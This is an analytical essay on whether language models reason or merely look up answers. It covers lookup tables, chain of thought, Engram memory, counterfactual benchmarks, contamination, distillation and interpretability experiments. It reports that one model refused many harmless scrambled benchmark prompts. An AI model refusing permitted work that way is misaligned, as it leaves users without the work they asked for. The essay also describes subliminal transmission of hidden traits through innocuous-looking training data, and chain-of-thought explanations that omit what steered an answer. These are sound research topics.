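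Block himself described a machine that might reuse very little. He pointed out that most people would do badly in a long Turing test, because they would misread sentences, get bored, reply by free association and complain about having to take part. A machine that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small number of stored conversation trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. It wouldn't need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, so the size of the universe doesn't rule it out.

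## Machines part way between a transformer and a table

How large a table has to be depends partly on how often a machine reads it. Suppose a machine must add any two numbers of up to ten digits. If it may read the table only once per sum, the table needs an entry for every pair of numbers, or 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. A child with a pencil adds one column at a time. Each column involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so she needs a table of only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, which she reads once per column.

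To add 478 and 356, a machine with the small table looks up (8, 6, 0) and finds the digit 4 and a carry of 1. Then it looks up (7, 5, 1), which gives 3 and another carry, and (4, 3, 1), which gives 8 and no carry. The sum is 834, and the machine can add numbers with a thousand digits using the same 200 entries.

This machine resembles the arithmetic circuit more than the memory chip. It has an intermediate variable, the carry, and it uses each entry for many sums. Changing the digit stored at (7, 5, 1) would make the answers to about 4 per cent of all sums of two ten-digit numbers wrong, while a wrong entry in the large table affects only one sum. Yet the machine only looks things up and passes the carry along. The fact that a machine only looks things up is therefore a poor reason to deny that it works something out, unless it does just one lookup.

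### Two tables for one chatbot

We can also build either kind of table from a language model's outputs. Suppose for simplicity that the model always picks its most likely token, so each question has one answer. One table could store whole answers, and a program would read it once per question. The full table stores next-token probabilities, and a program reads it once per token, adding each token to the key for the next lookup.

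The next-token table and the table of whole answers print the same text, including any chain of thought, but they respond differently if somebody edits the working partway through. If somebody changes a 24 to 25 in the working for 7 × 8, the next-token table looks up a new key and may give a different answer. The table of whole answers has already supplied the rest of the line, so it still ends in 56.

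Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define chain of thought as exactly this kind of loop. If *x* is the question, TF is the transformer and the dot means "add at the end", then

*f*⁰(*x*) = *x*,  *f*ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = *f*ᵏ(*x*) · TF(*f*ᵏ(*x*)).

The table returns the same token as TF for every text, so replacing TF with the table leaves every stage of the writing unchanged, even if someone edits the text halfway through. The replacement removes the computation TF performs between reading the text and producing each token.

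The loop gives the full table intermediate results, but not shared mechanisms like the adding machine's. The adder keeps only the carry from earlier columns, so it can use the same entry many times. The full table's key is the entire context, so a wrong entry affects only texts that pass through exactly that context. While a growing text still fits in the window, the program never reads the same entry twice.

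Someone who thinks reasoning requires both can still deny that the table reasons, but anyone who requires only that a conclusion depend on earlier steps should probably accept that the table reasons whenever it writes out its steps. That is a substantial concession, because current models write out many steps.

### What written steps add to a transformer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another before producing a token. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

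Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. A transformer that writes no intermediate steps, and whose numbers have realistic limits on their precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

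Following a street game with five cups may be a task outside this class. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and at the end you have to say where each cup is. There are 10 possible swaps and 120 possible orders, so a table of 1,200 entries that gives the new order after each swap can follow a game of any length. A table read only once would need 10²⁰ entries for a game of twenty swaps. Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can follow games of every length, though nobody has proved it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on a similar assumption for another example, deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

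Writing down the order of the cups after each swap removes the difficulty, because each step then needs only the latest order and the next swap. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the number of written steps greatly affects which problems a transformer can solve. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If it may grow as some fixed power of the length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. These are the problems an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the length. With no limit on written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. In August 2026 it was still unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME.

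These theorems describe what happens as problems grow, whereas a real model has a fixed window, so applying them to a finite table needs some care. For inputs of limited length, a circuit a few layers deep can compute anything if it is large enough, because a lookup table is itself such a circuit. One set of gates matches the input against the keys, and another combines their signals into the output. But a transformer of practical size has no room for a huge shallow circuit, so the theorems still show that it must write down some of the steps when a problem needs a long series of dependent ones.

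*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved several of the results about what transformers can compute with written steps, but it notes that these results don't directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well.

### How much of the reasoning is in the text

Some of a model's work never appears in the text it writes. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which other researchers translated a model's internal state into English, layer by layer, at the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the translation described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and at layer 6 it described Diana. The model identified her in stages without writing anything, and a table of its outputs would omit those stages.

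Models could also do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. Xu and Sato compare chain of thought with what they call latent thought, in which a model feeds its internal lists of numbers back into itself instead of writing tokens. To work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), a chain of thought can write 5, then 9, then 45. Latent thought can compute the 5 and the 9 together in one round and multiply them in the next, so it needs fewer rounds and writes neither 5 nor 9. A table made from such a model would go straight from the question to 45. Two tables could therefore give the same answers while one preserves many reasoning steps and the other preserves none, depending on how the models were designed.

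Even a model that writes a lot may not depend on what it writes. Readers usually want a chain of thought to be "faithful", which can mean that the answer depends on the written steps or that the steps describe the computation behind the answer. An experimenter can test for dependence by changing a step and letting the model continue. The full table would behave identically in that test, so it is exactly as faithful as the model in the first sense.

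It is harder to find out whether the steps describe the hidden computation. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, and the model writes a page of argument for B without mentioning the professor. If the answer changes when we delete the remark, then the remark affected the answer and the written explanation is incomplete. The table gets the same result as the model on this test too. In the transformer, some internal state must have carried the remark's influence to the argument, whereas in the table the remark is just part of the key. We would have to look inside the model to complete the explanation.

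Kempt and Lavie give the extreme example of models that do as well on some tasks with meaningless filler as with reasoning steps. Each filler token gives the transformer's layers another position at which to compute, but only makes the table's key longer. If the model uses those extra positions, the useful computation happens in its layers rather than in the text.

### Replacing the model piece by piece

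We can also move from the transformer to the full table gradually, and engineers have already taken the first step. As a transformer reads, it computes lists of numbers for each token that later tokens will need. The software keeps these lists in a cache instead of recomputing them. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek whose main cache takes 890 bytes per token. The system can also save cached lists on disk and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. If some are missing, it recomputes them approximately from the most recent stretch of text. The choice between storing a result and recomputing it depends here on the resources each requires, and nobody would say that the model stops reasoning when the software reuses a stored result.

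Next, suppose we replace part of a layer with a table. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which takes the list of numbers *x* for one token and computes

ff(*x*) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁*x* + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A table could store ff(*x*) for every possible *x*. It would be absurdly large, with about 10¹²³³⁰ entries if *x* has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each. But all that the machine would lose is the intermediate result inside the brackets. Everything before and after would go on as usual.

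We could save space by storing only the lists of numbers that can occur when the model reads some text, and the machine would behave the same in normal use. However, if an experimenter changed one of the numbers on its way into the layer, the smaller table might have no entry for the new list, and the machine would stop. The larger table would support this intervention, passing the change on to the next layer just as the original network would.

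The rest of a layer, called attention, combines the lists of different tokens, so a table for it needs all of those lists in its key. Suppose we build such a table anyway for every layer. For a model with thirty layers, a program then reads thirty tables in order. The program does no arithmetic, but the same numbers still pass from one layer to the next. An experimenter who recorded or altered those numbers between layers would get the same results as with the transformer.

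Replacing each layer's arithmetic with a lookup preserves the intermediate results between layers. They disappear only when we merge tables. We can combine two neighbouring tables into one that goes directly from the input of the first layer to the output of the next, so the list of numbers between them is never produced. After enough mergers, a single table leads from the text to the probabilities for the next token, and this is the full table.

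### Cellular automata and Turing machines

The same thing happens in a simpler system that works entirely by lookup. John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A table with 2⁹ = 512 entries therefore contains the whole rule. People have built working computers inside the game, so a large enough grid could run a language model.

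The table can also cover larger blocks. A block of 4 × 4 cells determines its central four cells one step later, so a table for such blocks needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries. A block of 8 × 8 determines its central sixteen cells two steps later. A table for these blocks needs 2⁶⁴ entries, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but it skips the step in between. If the blocks keep growing, the table eventually has an entry for every possible starting grid and gives the grid a million steps later in a single read. Hashlife, a program Bill Gosper invented in the 1980s, uses this idea by storing the futures of blocks it has already processed.

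Both machines work purely by lookup, but if the grid is running a program that reasons, the 512-entry machine goes through every step of the program and the largest table goes through none. A sceptic who says that lookup can never amount to reasoning must also deny that the 512-entry machine, or any computer built in the game, could reason.

Some people conclude from examples like this that a giant lookup table must be able to think. They argue that a Turing machine could simulate a brain and is only a lookup table. For each internal state and tape symbol, its table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some universal Turing machines, which can run any program, have fewer than thirty entries.

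One answer is that a Turing machine and a finite table differ mathematically. A Turing machine may run forever on some inputs, and no general method can determine in every case whether it will. A finite table always answers after one read. Its entries could record which inputs make the machine run forever, but no general method could find all of those inputs. This is correct but matters little for a transformer, which always finishes its pass through the layers.

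The more relevant difference is that the Turing machine has a tape and a loop as well as a table. The tape holds the intermediate results, and a table of thirty entries doesn't contain the thoughts of every brain the machine could simulate. The argument depends on calling both the whole machine and its table a "lookup table", but what is true of the machine needn't be true of its table. The argument does refute the opposite mistake of inferring that a machine can't reason because it consists of a small table and a simple procedure for reading it.

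### A working model with a lookup table inside

Machines that combine a transformer with lookup tables are already in use. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University designed a table called Engram that is trained together with the rest of a model. They argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on recognising names and set phrases, and call this "an expensive runtime reconstruction of a static lookup table".

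Engram's lookup uses only the last few tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, uses the example of "New York City" for a similar table. At "City", Engram's keys are "York City" and "New York City". Engram ignores differences such as capital letters, then applies eight hash functions to each key and fetches sixteen rows of learned numbers, which it joins into one list. Unlike an ordinary hash map, it doesn't check that a row belongs to the right phrase. Two phrases can share a row, but with several hash functions they are unlikely to share all their rows.

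The list that comes back doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so it may be irrelevant. A gate decides how much of it to use. If **e** is the fetched list and **h** is the model's current list for that token, which reflects the earlier text, the gate is

α = σ(norm(**h**) · norm(W_K**e**) / √*d*),

where W_K contains learned weights, *d* is the length of **h**, norm rescales a list to a standard size and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the fetched information by α and adds it to **h**. If the table's information doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the lookup has almost no effect.

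Cheng and colleagues studied how much of a model should be a lookup table. Many large models divide parts of their layers into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are idle at any moment. The researchers moved some of these idle weights from the experts to the table, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed. The best models had 20 to 25 per cent of the idle weights in the table. At about 60 per cent the advantage was gone, and beyond that the models got worse. The researchers summed this up as "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

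They then compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, one with an Engram table and one without. The table raised the score from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, though one would expect a table of phrases to help mainly with facts. A key of three tokens can't contain a reasoning problem, so the table can't have supplied the solutions. Cheng and colleagues think it frees the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the internal lists at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model. Similar lists don't prove that the layers do the same job, but the explanation fits both the test scores and the similarity between layers.

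When the researchers switched off a trained model's table, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answers are in the text. These figures show which tasks depended on the table, but not what a model trained without one would lack, because this model had learned to rely on it.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 10 September, has 196 billion weights in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set everything in the tables to zero. The model's score on PopQA, a test about little-known people and things, fell by 36.8 points from 52.4. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues also recorded the gate's values on the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" The gate was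 only 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the pieces of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly named Anthony Burgess with the tables intact, but named Ellen Gilchrist when they were heavily compressed.

Kellogg, writing about a Qwen model with 20.5 billion weights in a table of this kind, sees the design as separating obscure knowledge from the core of reasoning. The experiments support that only in part, since the table also improved scores on reasoning tasks by taking over routine work. This table is also very different from the full table. Its keys are short, so a row for "Princess of Wales" serves every text that contains the phrase, and it returns material for further computation instead of an answer.

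About 26 per cent of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's weights are in lookup tables. Whether lookup replaces reasoning depends on what the model looks up and what it does next, so we can't infer from this percentage how much the model reasons.

### Degrees of reasoning or a vague word

A behaviourist can use the gradual series to argue that the full table reasons. The outputs never change from one machine to the next, and no single replacement seems important enough to end the reasoning. But a similar argument would show that nobody goes bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference.

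Baldness is vague, and it also comes in degrees because the number of hairs can decrease. The process theorist has to say what quantity decreases along the series from the transformer to the table. One candidate is the number of intermediate results the machine computes and uses. Another is how widely it uses the same mechanisms for different inputs.

The number of intermediate results and the sharing of mechanisms don't decrease together. Replacing a layer with a table of all its possible inputs immediately ends the sharing inside that layer, because the entries are independent of one another, but the results that pass between layers remain until somebody merges the tables. The adding machine shares its entries very widely but carries only a single 0 or 1 from one column to the next. We can compare two machines on either property, but to say which one reasons more, we would have to decide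 how much each property counts, and nothing in the series settles that.

So "reasons" is vague for machines in the middle of the series, and learning more about them probably can't remove the vagueness. The full table at the end of the series is a clearer case, just as a man with no hair is clearly bald even if we can't say how many hairs it takes to stop being bald. Within a single read, the table computes no intermediate results and shares nothing between entries, so both quantities are zero.

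## Experiments that look only at outputs

No test of outputs can distinguish a transformer from its full lookup table, but nobody can build a full table. In practice, experimenters worry that a trained model might work like a partial table, with a great many answers stored from its training text and little ability to do anything else. Output tests can check this because a partial table has no answer for some inputs.

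Yetman gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. It has no entry for 13 × 12, though anyone with a method for multiplying can work out the answer. To try this on a language model, an experimenter needs questions whose answers aren't in the training text, which is hard when that text covers much of the internet. One solution is to train a small model on data the experimenter controls. Yetman describes a transformer called Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They left out a quarter of the tree of possible games, then tested the model on games from the whole tree. It chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as a model trained without the gap. A table of the training games would have had no entry for many of the positions in the test games.

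### Changing one number

Experimenters testing a model that somebody else trained usually alter a well-known problem. Suppose the problem asks how many rolls a baker needs to put 8 in each of 7 bags. If the 8 becomes a 9, a stored answer will still be 56, while anything that multiplies will give 63. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this design, changing one number in each problem. It also includes paraphrases that keep the numbers the same, so a model that calculates should change its answer when the number changes and keep it when only the wording does.

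The design also detects a looser kind of table, one that finds the stored item most like the input. Some critics think that language models work by this "approximate retrieval". Yetman imagines an English–French translator that files words by their pairs of letters. "Kitty" is not on file, but it shares enough pairs with "kitten" for the translator to return *chaton*. A program that fetched the most similar baker problem would still return 56. A more complex program could average the stored answers for 8 rolls and 10 rolls, 56 and 70, to get the correct answer, 63, but it would then be calculating an answer from two others, not just looking one up.

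Experimenters can change the rules as well as the numbers. In base 9 arithmetic, for example, 7 × 8 is written 62. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks. GPT-4 had some success on the altered versions but did consistently worse on them than on the ordinary ones. Other critics rearranged the alphabet in letter puzzles to challenge an earlier claim that models can reason by analogy. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded with evidence that models could solve those puzzles too.

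The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). It turns school mathematics problems into templates so that a program can change the numbers and surface wording (*ReverseMath*, 2026). Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent when problems included one added clause that only seemed relevant (*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, 2026). Many people took such results to show that models only match patterns.

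*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a retest of 20 models on the templates, with better statistics. Only 8 showed a significant drop between the original problems and the new versions. The new versions also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. People also make more mistakes with larger numbers, so a drop of this kind does not by itself show memorisation. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

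### Later tests and what a drop means

Scores dropped sharply in some later tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models on reasoning from rules that contradict known facts. A model with 7 billion weights scored 74.8 per cent on a comparison set but 41.2 per cent on this test, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2 to 36.0. In their chains of thought, the models used facts learned in training instead of the rules in the questions.

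*MemoReason* (2026) tests a gentler change, asking models questions about a document and then about a version in which invented names replace the real ones. All nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed along with the names. On the arithmetic questions in this group, only six models had significant drops, of between 4.7 and 7.2 per cent. Where the answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse. A model that only recited what it had stored about the real people would have got nearly all of the changed answers wrong. Familiar names seem to help these models, but they don't seem to account for all of the correct answers.

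Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the letters of each word, interleaved two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each time, they told the model how to undo the change. The strongest commercial models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts. Among models with public weights, accuracy dropped by up to 54 per cent on average and up to 100 per cent on some changes.

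This test is less informative about memorisation than it looks. Scrambling doesn't change the right answer, so a model could pass by unscrambling the text, recognising the problem and remembering the answer. A model that is good at mathematics could also fail because it can't unscramble text. Golikov and colleagues found another cause of failure unrelated to memorisation. When they gave models with public weights several ordinary problems in a row, the models did worse on the last one than when it was given alone, apparently because their earlier working interfered.

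A drop in accuracy after the inputs are changed doesn't show that a model looks up its answers. Steady accuracy is good evidence against stored answers only if the change to the input also changed the correct answer. Yetman thinks success on unfamiliar inputs suggests that a model has internal representations but doesn't establish it, because different general processes could have produced the answers.

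### Near-copies in the training text

Changed-problem tests assume that the changed problem is new to the model, but the training data can contain the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such near-copies in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a near-copy if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test problem. For instance, one test problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3], and the training data contained a program that does this.

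Spiesberger and colleagues searched a one per cent sample of the text from the main stage of training and all of the data from the later stages. Every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, had at least one near-copy in this data, and so did 76 per cent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers try to remove test problems from training data, but their filters mostly look for matching strings of text. No single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the near-copies they found.

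To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 further on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. When they trained it on exact copies of MBPP problems, its accuracy rose from 46.4 to 63.0 per cent on the half it had seen, but only to 48.8 on the other half. A lookup table that covered only some of the problems would behave in roughly the same way.

The result was different for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66.0 per cent to 87.9 on the problems the model had seen and to 87.3 on those it hadn't. Stored answers can't explain the improvement on unseen problems. But the model didn't improve on a different set of detective puzzles, scoring 28.3 per cent before and 27.7 after. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". They acknowledge that the detective puzzles are a weak comparison, because guessing would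 score about 24 per cent and the puzzles may have been too hard for the model.

A few near-copies of test problems in the training data are enough to raise benchmark accuracy. Training three models on data with four reworded copies of each MuSR test problem per 10,000 examples raised their accuracy on unseen MuSR problems by 10 to 11 percentage points, compared with training on clean data. That rate was estimated from the naturally occurring near-copies of MBPP problems.

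The MuSR result suggests a possibility besides stored answers and general reasoning. A model can learn a method that works on every murder mystery written to one recipe and on nothing else. Such a method applies the same mechanism to many inputs, as the adding machine does for its 200 entries, but to fewer than the benchmark's name suggests.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination can't explain a correct answer that didn't exist when the model was trained. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the maximum is five pairs, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof,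 as the technology site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026).

Nobody had found a disproof in eighty years, so a store of answers that people had already found could not have contained one. The result rules out that kind of partial table for this problem, and is more convincing than any altered school exercise. The model may still have combined known techniques from its training text, but human mathematicians do that too, and much of their work is choosing which techniques to combine and how.

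A new answer could also come from blind search, as when a program tries random pairs of numbers until two of them multiply to 8,051. Another result from 2026 makes blind search less plausible as a general explanation. With the help of Anthropic's model Fable, researchers found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial mapping can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

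Neither result rules out a table filled with the model's own outputs. Such a table would print the same disproof, but the discovery would have happened when somebody ran the model to fill it. Someone who thinks process matters can still count the disproof as strong evidence that something in the model's past or present did more than retrieve an answer, and will want to know what that something was.

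### A cache and a student

Suppose we store a model's answers to a million questions in a hash map. This gives us a cache, which returns the stored answer when a user repeats a question exactly. If they add a comma, the key changes and the cache returns nothing, unless a programmer has set it to ignore commas.

We can also train another model on the recordings. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the two models the teacher and the student. For each context, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

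loss = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gave to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If we recorded only the teacher's text, then *p* is 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for all the others, and the student learns nothing directly about the tokens that came close.

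The MuSR experiment was a distillation of this second kind. The student's training material included Claude Opus 4.5's worked solutions to 125 problems. The student scored 87.3 per cent on the other 125 problems, where a cache of those solutions would have scored zero. The student could already solve about two thirds of those other problems before this training.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. They then had this model, the teacher, answer 11,000 general instructions, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. The student, a fresh copy of the original model trained only on those answers, scored 59.8 per cent at counting letters. In an earlier version of the experiment, the student scored 44.1 per cent, while a control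 student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6. So the improvement came from something in the teacher's answers, even though those about counting letters had been removed.

### Learning to like cats from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student model on the remaining replies, without giving it the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

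In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The size of the effect depended on the training method. The student named cats 3 per cent of the time when training could change all of its weights freely, and 87 per cent of the time with the most restricted form of LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them.

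Feng and colleagues suggest an explanation that bears on lookup tables. A student can fit the recordings by memorising each one, which takes more capacity with every new sequence, or by picking up the teacher's general tendency, which takes the same capacity however many sequences there are. Limiting the student's capacity or giving it more sequences therefore favours the general tendency. The researchers trained students on the same 10,000 sequences forty times. The students soon learned to reproduce the sequences, but those with larger LoRA corrections picked up less of the teacher's preference for cats than similar students that had seen 25,800 different sequences twice.

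The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. One of these students mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent when the instruction identified it as Qwen. Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect was an artefact of LoRA, because it vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues later found that with enough data (500,000 sequences), students came to favour cats even without LoRA.

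### Why the starting model matters

In most of these experiments, teacher and student begin as copies of the same model. A short calculation shows why this helps. Let the shared starting weights be θ and the teacher's weights be θ + δ, where δ is the small change that made it love cats. That change also shifts the teacher's outputs on number prompts, by approximately *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. Now train the student to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, take its product with δ:

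δ · *J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|² ≥ 0.

The product can't be negative, so as long as the changes are small, training the student to match the teacher's numbers never moves its weights away from the teacher's overall. If the numbers shift at all, the student's weights move towards the teacher's, and the student may pick up the teacher's preference for cats. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

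Experiments mostly support this. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5 per cent, no better than its original 9.8, although training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes the effect largely to features of a model's internal states that other models don't share.

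Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. Using small Pythia models, they measured how much more probability a student gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a matched control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students beat every control, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19 per cent beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In another set-up, where the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, coming from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

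### What the recordings carry

Part of the signal in the numbers is simply their frequency. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its replies with each number, then made up new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, the made-up sequences produced between 40 and 92 per cent of the original effect. In the OLMo models, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, so more of the signal there must lie in how the numbers follow one another.

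A model's probabilities can carry more information about what it has learned than its text does. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model, the teacher, to imitate a tiny, randomly weighted neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. They scored the imitation by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model's answers account for. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words scored 0.38, better than the 0.27 of the best straight-line formula. A student trained only on the words themselves scored 0.00, though it learned to answer with four numbers. The full table stores probabilities, so even its entries about gardening could contain traces of what the model learned about other subjects.

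The recordings don't have to contain the teacher's skill in an active form for a student to learn it from them. A cache of the number sequences has no entry for a question about favourite animals, and a cache of the 11,000 answers can't count the letters in a new list of words. After training has changed its weights, the student can answer the question and count the letters. Similarly, suppose you read that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7. You may use this list as evidence to work out the rule, which is to double the number and add one, and then apply it to find that 10 goes with 21.

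The Nemotron result shows that the effect of training on the recordings depends heavily on the student. The same kind of recordings more than doubled one model's score but didn't raise the score of another that was quite capable of learning the task. If the recordings could count letters by themselves, it shouldn't matter which model we trained on them. They carried information about the teacher's weights, in a form that only a similar network could easily use.

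## Experiments inside trained models

When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it can't be reciting an answer from its training text, but the output doesn't show how it reached the solution. To find out, researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on its outputs.

### Three hundred cities

Suppose a machine has to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It covers 300 cities, 50 states and ten facts about each state, such as its capital and its governor. A flat table with an entry for every pair of city and fact needs 300 × 10 = 3,000 entries. A two-step design looks up the city's state (300 entries) and then the fact about that state (50 × 10 = 500 entries), for a total of 800.

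Both machines give the same 3,000 answers. But suppose Texas adopts a new bird. In the two-step store, we change one entry, and the machine gives the new bird for every Texan city. In the flat table, we have to change an entry for each city in the state, six on average, and if we forget Houston, the machine will still give the old bird for it.

We can also change an intermediate value while the machine is working. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the two-step machine first looks up "Texas", then uses it for the second lookup. If we replace "Texas" with "California" between the two steps, it answers "Sacramento". The same replacement also produces California's governor, state bird and so on, though we haven't edited any of those entries. A single change that correctly alters many outputs is evidence of an intermediate variable. The flat table has no such variable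 to change, because it goes straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

The test must change something the machine has worked out, because replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the question would change all ten answers in both machines and so wouldn't tell them apart. A machine that passes the test may still rely on lookup, since the two-step machine passes using only lookups.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

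Finding "Texas" inside a transformer is harder, because nobody has labelled its numbers and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The second network has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features strengthened which others on a particular prompt to form a hypothesis about Claude, then tested it by strengthening or weakening the corresponding patterns in Claude.

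Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin". The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, that the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and that the Texas and capital-naming features together produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

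The researchers then ran a matching prompt about Oakland to find the features for California, and substituted them for the Texas features while Claude was processing the question about Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento". Some other substitutions, involving places that aren't US states, needed a stronger intervention.

The researchers also traced a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. So Claude seems to contain both a two-step store and something like an entry from the flat table, and both contribute to the same answer. The California experiment shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed the Texas features much more strongly than ordinary text would.

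### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses two routes to add, but here each supplies a different part of the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how it completed "calc: 36+59=". One route estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to "ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

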